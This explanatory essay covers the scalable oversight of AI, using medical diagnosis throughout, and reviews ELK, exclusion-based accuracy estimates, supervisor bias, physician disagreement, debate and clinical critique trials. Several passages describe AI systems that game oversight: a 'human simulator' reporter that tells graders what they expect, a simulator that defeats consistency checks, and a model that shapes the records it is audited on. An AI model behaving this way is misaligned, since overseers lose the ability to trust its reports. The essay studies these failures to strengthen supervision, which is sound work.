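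Suppose a network has learned to predict survival from tumour slides. Its developers add a reporter that indicates whether cancer has invaded a blood vessel, and train it on pathologists' answers. Of 1,000 slides, 100 show invasion, and the pathologists miss 30 of these. If the reporter is a direct translator, it reports all 100 and agrees with the pathologists on 97% of the slides. If it is a human simulator, it learns which invasions pathologists overlook and answers "no" for those 30, so it agrees with them on every slide.

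A special stain can reveal invasion that pathologists can't see on an ordinary slide. If the developers use such stains to label some difficult slides, the human simulator will get those slides wrong and score lower. The vault may have no equivalent test, and Christiano and colleagues are more concerned with questions for which nobody can produce a reliable label.

A second difficulty is that the model's categories may not match people's. The Alignment Research Center calls this the core of the problem in *ARC's first technical report*, its announcement of the work. Translating between them is sometimes easy. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the reporter can find the diamond by searching those points. But a network might rely on a mixture of features for which there is no human concept. Experts can be taught some features, as they were with the tumour cells beside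 fat, but others may be too subtle or too numerous to teach.

Even an honest translation can leave out an important distinction. Suppose the survival network divides "acinar" lung tumours into a dangerous half and a harmless half. If a pathologist asks whether a tumour is acinar, the correct answer is "yes" for both halves. The reporter would be truthful, but the pathologist would learn nothing about the new category.

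Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make training favour the direct translator. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor is large and unfamiliar enough, translating it could be even more complicated. Another is to check that answers are consistent across similar cases. If two neighbouring slices of a tumour show the same invasion, clearly in one and faintly in the other, a reporter that answers "yes" for the first and "no" for the second may be predicting what pathologists will notice. But a more capable reporter could learn to make its answers look consistent. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, and describes a simulator that would defeat it by choosing at random among answers people would find plausible.

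These are worst-case arguments, and we can't tell from them how often training would produce a human simulator. But a simple version of the problem already exists. When Xu and colleagues trained networks on BiomedCLIP's systematically flawed labels, the networks ended up about as accurate as BiomedCLIP.

### Asking specialists only what they can rule out

Another approach is to ask people only for judgements they can make reliably. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such exclusions, even if nobody can supply the right answers.

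Suppose each question has $K$ options, of which exactly one is right. The researchers pick an option at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is the answer. If the specialist says no, that option is ruled out, and every wrong option has the same chance of being the one excluded. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy. The model is wrong with probability $1-A$, and its choice is then one of the $K-1$ wrong options. The rate $r$ at which it chooses the excluded option is therefore

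$$r = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = 1-(K-1)\,r$$

If there are four options and the model chooses the excluded one 5% of the time, its accuracy is $1 - 3 \times 0.05$, or 85%.

An exclusion carries less information than a full answer. With 1,000 exclusions, the 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 81% to 89%. Matching the precision of full answers takes $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many exclusions. That is 3.4 times as many here and about 17 times as many with 16 options.

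Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions with known answers. On US medical licensing questions, 300 exclusions per run gave an average estimate of 92.7% for a small OpenAI model, the same as the full set of answers gave. The method did worse when the task was sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the original set of 496 reports, the exclusions gave an estimate of 11%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points in a typical run. Combining exclusions with full answers made the estimates more stable.

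They also used exclusions to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and the classification of medical abstracts. For each search method, they tried both the raw and the corrected score and reported whichever worked better, which may slightly overstate the result.

No specialists took part in the experiments. The researchers generated the exclusions from the correct answers, so the results confirm the algebra but can't show how often a real cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart disease.

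When specialists make such mistakes, the method can't distinguish a perfect model from one that repeats them. Suppose there are four options, and specialists wrongly reject 10% of the cases in their own field but make no other errors. Of 1,000 questions, 250 go to the right specialist, who rejects 25 of them. The other 750 go to specialists who correctly say no, making 775 exclusions in all. A perfect model chooses the excluded option in 25 of the 775, so the formula puts its accuracy at 90%. Now suppose a second model has learned which cases the specialists miss and gives a wrong answer only in those. It is wrong on 100 questions, and on average 25 of them go to the specialist who rules out its answer. It therefore also chooses the excluded option in 25 of the 775, and the formula gives it the same 90%.

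It also assumes that the right answer is on the list. A new disease category would not be.

### Supervisors who have seen the AI's answer

People who check an AI system's work usually know its answers, and this can affect their judgement. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with people who were not experts in the subjects. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right. It answered three-quarters of the questions correctly.

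In the first experiment, 192 people answered two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% afterwards, but they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both options, which made no significant difference overall but helped on the questions the AI got wrong.

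In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw the AI's answer and then had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Their accuracy was 73% to 74%, the same as that of ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer. Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any support for part of the answer as support for its conclusion. The effect persisted when later participants earned $15 for every correct answer.

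The AI systems were old and the participants were not professionals, but wrong AI suggestions mislead doctors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 50 cases, after ten correct ones had built up trust. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which wrong AI recommendations lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of training in using AI.

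Supervisors should record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer can't influence them, just as reviewers of disputed cases shouldn't see the model's output. Judging independently first is impractical when the AI has written 10,000 lines of software, because nobody will write their own version before checking it.

### Why doctors disagree about AI answers

Supervisors who work independently also disagree with each other. HealthBench, a test of medical AI published by OpenAI, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI answer met a criterion, such as asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians judged 77% of answers acceptable, so much of their agreement would have happened by chance. Kappa, which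 corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas found few explanations for disagreement between physicians. The wording of the criterion, the medical specialty and the individual physician made little difference. Missing information mattered most. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When medicine had no clear answer, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain. This isn't very surprising, since doctors can agree that an answer should admit doubt even if they don't know the diagnosis.

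Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas put the unexplained share at about 97%. That figure considers each of the best predictors separately. Together they might explain somewhat more, but most of the disagreement would remain unexplained. The paper also reports a residual of 81.8%, which is the variation in the physicians' *grades*, not in their disagreement, that remains after allowing for the physician and the criterion. It therefore includes real differences between good and bad answers on which the physicians agreed.

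Unexplained disagreement may not be random. In 94% of cases only two physicians gave a grade, and no physician graded the same case twice. The study therefore can't distinguish a doctor with a consistent but unusual view from one who would answer differently next week. A developer would need to know which, because averaging more grades reduces random variation but can hide a minority view that is correct.

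Someone still has to choose a standard when an AI grader replaces the physicians. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two clinicians reviewed the same 100 AI answers, with borderline cases over-represented. One accepted 26% and the other 13%. The AI grader accepted 14% and agreed almost perfectly with the stricter clinician. But in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the AI graders were more lenient than that study's stricter clinician, which made the models they graded look safer.

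### Debate and critique

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument can recognise it once an opponent points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people who were not experts in the subjects. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, and each had two possible answers. The share of individual judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for an answer assigned to it, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

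The result favours debate over a single adviser, but guessing would be right 50% of the time. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic, so much of the gain could have come from weakening that belief rather than from recognising the better argument. Groups of judges who combined their votes, weighted by confidence, did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

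Researchers found that in panels of similar judges who discussed their answers, those in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In diverse panels, they gave way more often when they were wrong. A panel of pathologists who trained together could have the same weakness as the panels of similar judges, and this would affect its consensus labels.

No published debate experiment appears to have used clinicians as judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used health claims about COVID-19, but the judges couldn't look at the scientific sources. In *BLUEmed* (2026), two AI experts argue over whether a clinical note contains an error, and another AI model judges the debate without seeing the note. A radiologist judging a debate could look at the scan, so these results may not carry over.

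Clinicians have tested a simpler method, in which an AI system criticises their reasoning and they make the final decision. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases. The physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when the AI reviewed their answers and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The difference between the two AI-assisted scores could be due to chance. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the assisted physicians. After the AI reviewed their answers, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12. Other physicians graded the responses, and most items had no fixed answer, so a new but correct idea might not have earned any marks.

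The order of work affected the AI too. Everett and colleagues compared the first diagnoses of physicians and AI in a sample of 58 cases. When the AI saw the physician's list before giving its own, it repeated all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's answer. When the AI went first, the lists overlapped completely in 3% of cases. The AI's list is of little use as a check when it repeats the physician's.

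In the largest test, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to ordinary clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. An OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes as they worked and flagged possible errors. According to independent physicians who reviewed the records, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Reviews by GPT-4.1 showed larger reductions, of 19% and 22%. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant.

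This is encouraging evidence that AI criticism helps clinicians meet accepted standards. But the tool also influenced what clinicians wrote down, and the reviewers judged care from those notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* found that, on code and logic problems, most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message and further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. It recommends checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A hospital would need some cases with established diagnoses to check this.

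### What carries over from diagnosis

Supervisors of any AI system should check a sample of the answers on which they and the system agree. Amoei and colleagues propose doing this before a hospital adopts a medical AI model. Clinicians diagnose each case without the AI, the model diagnoses the same cases, and the hospital compares both with a reference standard. Their hypothetical example has 1,000 cases:

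| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 84.5% | 8.0% |
| Model wrong | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians and the model share 15 mistakes. Independent errors would produce only about 7 ($0.095 \times 0.075 = 0.71\%$). Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could reject a model if the shared mistakes exceed, for example, 1.2 times the expected number.

That ratio can be misleading. Suppose a better model is wrong in only 1% of cases, all of which the clinicians also get wrong. It makes fewer shared mistakes than the first model and none of its own, but it would fail the rule because its ratio is more than 10. The number of shared mistakes and the harm they cause are better grounds for a decision. The ratio is useful instead as a warning to the hospital not to treat agreement as confirmation.

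Supervisors can also look for evidence that neither they nor the AI produced. If an AI system says a program has a security flaw and the human reviewers say it doesn't, a working attack on a test copy shows that the AI is right. A failed attack is much weaker evidence for the reviewers, because a different attack might succeed.

Negative controls also apply to AI supervision. To check whether an AI system's explanations help supervisors, a developer can have the system argue for answers chosen at random. If the supervisors become just as confident in those answers, they are responding to persuasion rather than evidence. To test for a human simulator, the developer can change who the model is told will grade it. For example, the developer could give a slide-reading model that takes written instructions the same slide twice, each time with a note naming a different one of Lami's two groups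 of pathologists as the grader. If the diagnosis changes, the model is predicting what the graders will say, but if it stays the same, the model might still be predicting what pathologists in general will say.

Supervisors should judge a category by how well it serves its purpose. If an AI system sorts software faults into new groups, the company should ask whether repairing them in the new order prevents more failures, not whether engineers would have sorted them the same way.

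### What doesn't carry over

Many tasks have no equivalent of a biopsy or a death record. If an AI system advises a government on a tax reform, nobody will see what would have happened under the alternative. Later events don't reveal whether a legal judgment was fair. Supervisors can check parts of this work, such as the figures and quotations, but the conclusion may still depend on human judgement.

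Even when outcomes exist, they may come too late. Researchers followed the men in the prostate cancer trial for almost 15 years. A developer who releases a new model every few months can't wait that long, and old data won't contain the outcomes of a new kind of task. Testing on short tasks helps only if models that do well on them also do well on long ones.

The most serious difference is that a capable model could influence the evidence used to check it. A model that only classifies slides or X-rays can't change what they show, but one that writes the medical notes, orders the tests and decides whom to follow up affects everything an auditor will later read. If training rewards good-looking records, the system may learn to produce them whether or not patients get better, even without any intention to deceive.

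Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find actions that fool them all. For present systems, a practical precaution is to have a separate team choose the cases to audit and collect the outcomes, using records that the AI system can't edit. This will be hardest for systems that do research or manage other software, because their work requires wide access.

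### Who should have the final say

The best reason to leave authority with expert consensus is accountability. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis, and a professional body can discipline a doctor who ignored the accepted criteria. Consensus is also predictable, because doctors in different hospitals can apply the same written definition, which doesn't change when a company updates its model. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the American College of Physicians wants AI to support physicians' judgement and not displace it.

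The case against human supervision is that it can make decisions worse. Recchia's participants were less accurate than the AI they were checking. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The magazine also reports that people often override algorithms they know are more accurate, and that experts do so most. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions made the opposite mistake. If doctors trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others, they won't reliably catch its errors even when they have the final decision. Their skills may also decline as they depend on it more.

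Accountability is a reason for a doctor to decide on treatment, but it is not a reason to count every disagreement with expert consensus as an error. A hospital can require a doctor's approval for each treatment and still judge the model against biopsies, outcomes and blinded reviews. In tasks where no such evidence exists, supervisors may have to rely on expert consensus both to make decisions and to grade the model. They then have no good way to discover that the model was right when it disagreed with the experts.

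Authority can also shift as evidence accumulates, as it did when professional bodies adopted troponin to diagnose heart attacks and methylation to classify certain brain tumours. An AI system could gain authority in the same way, one well-tested task at a time, with a right of appeal for the people affected and regular audits by someone other than its developer.
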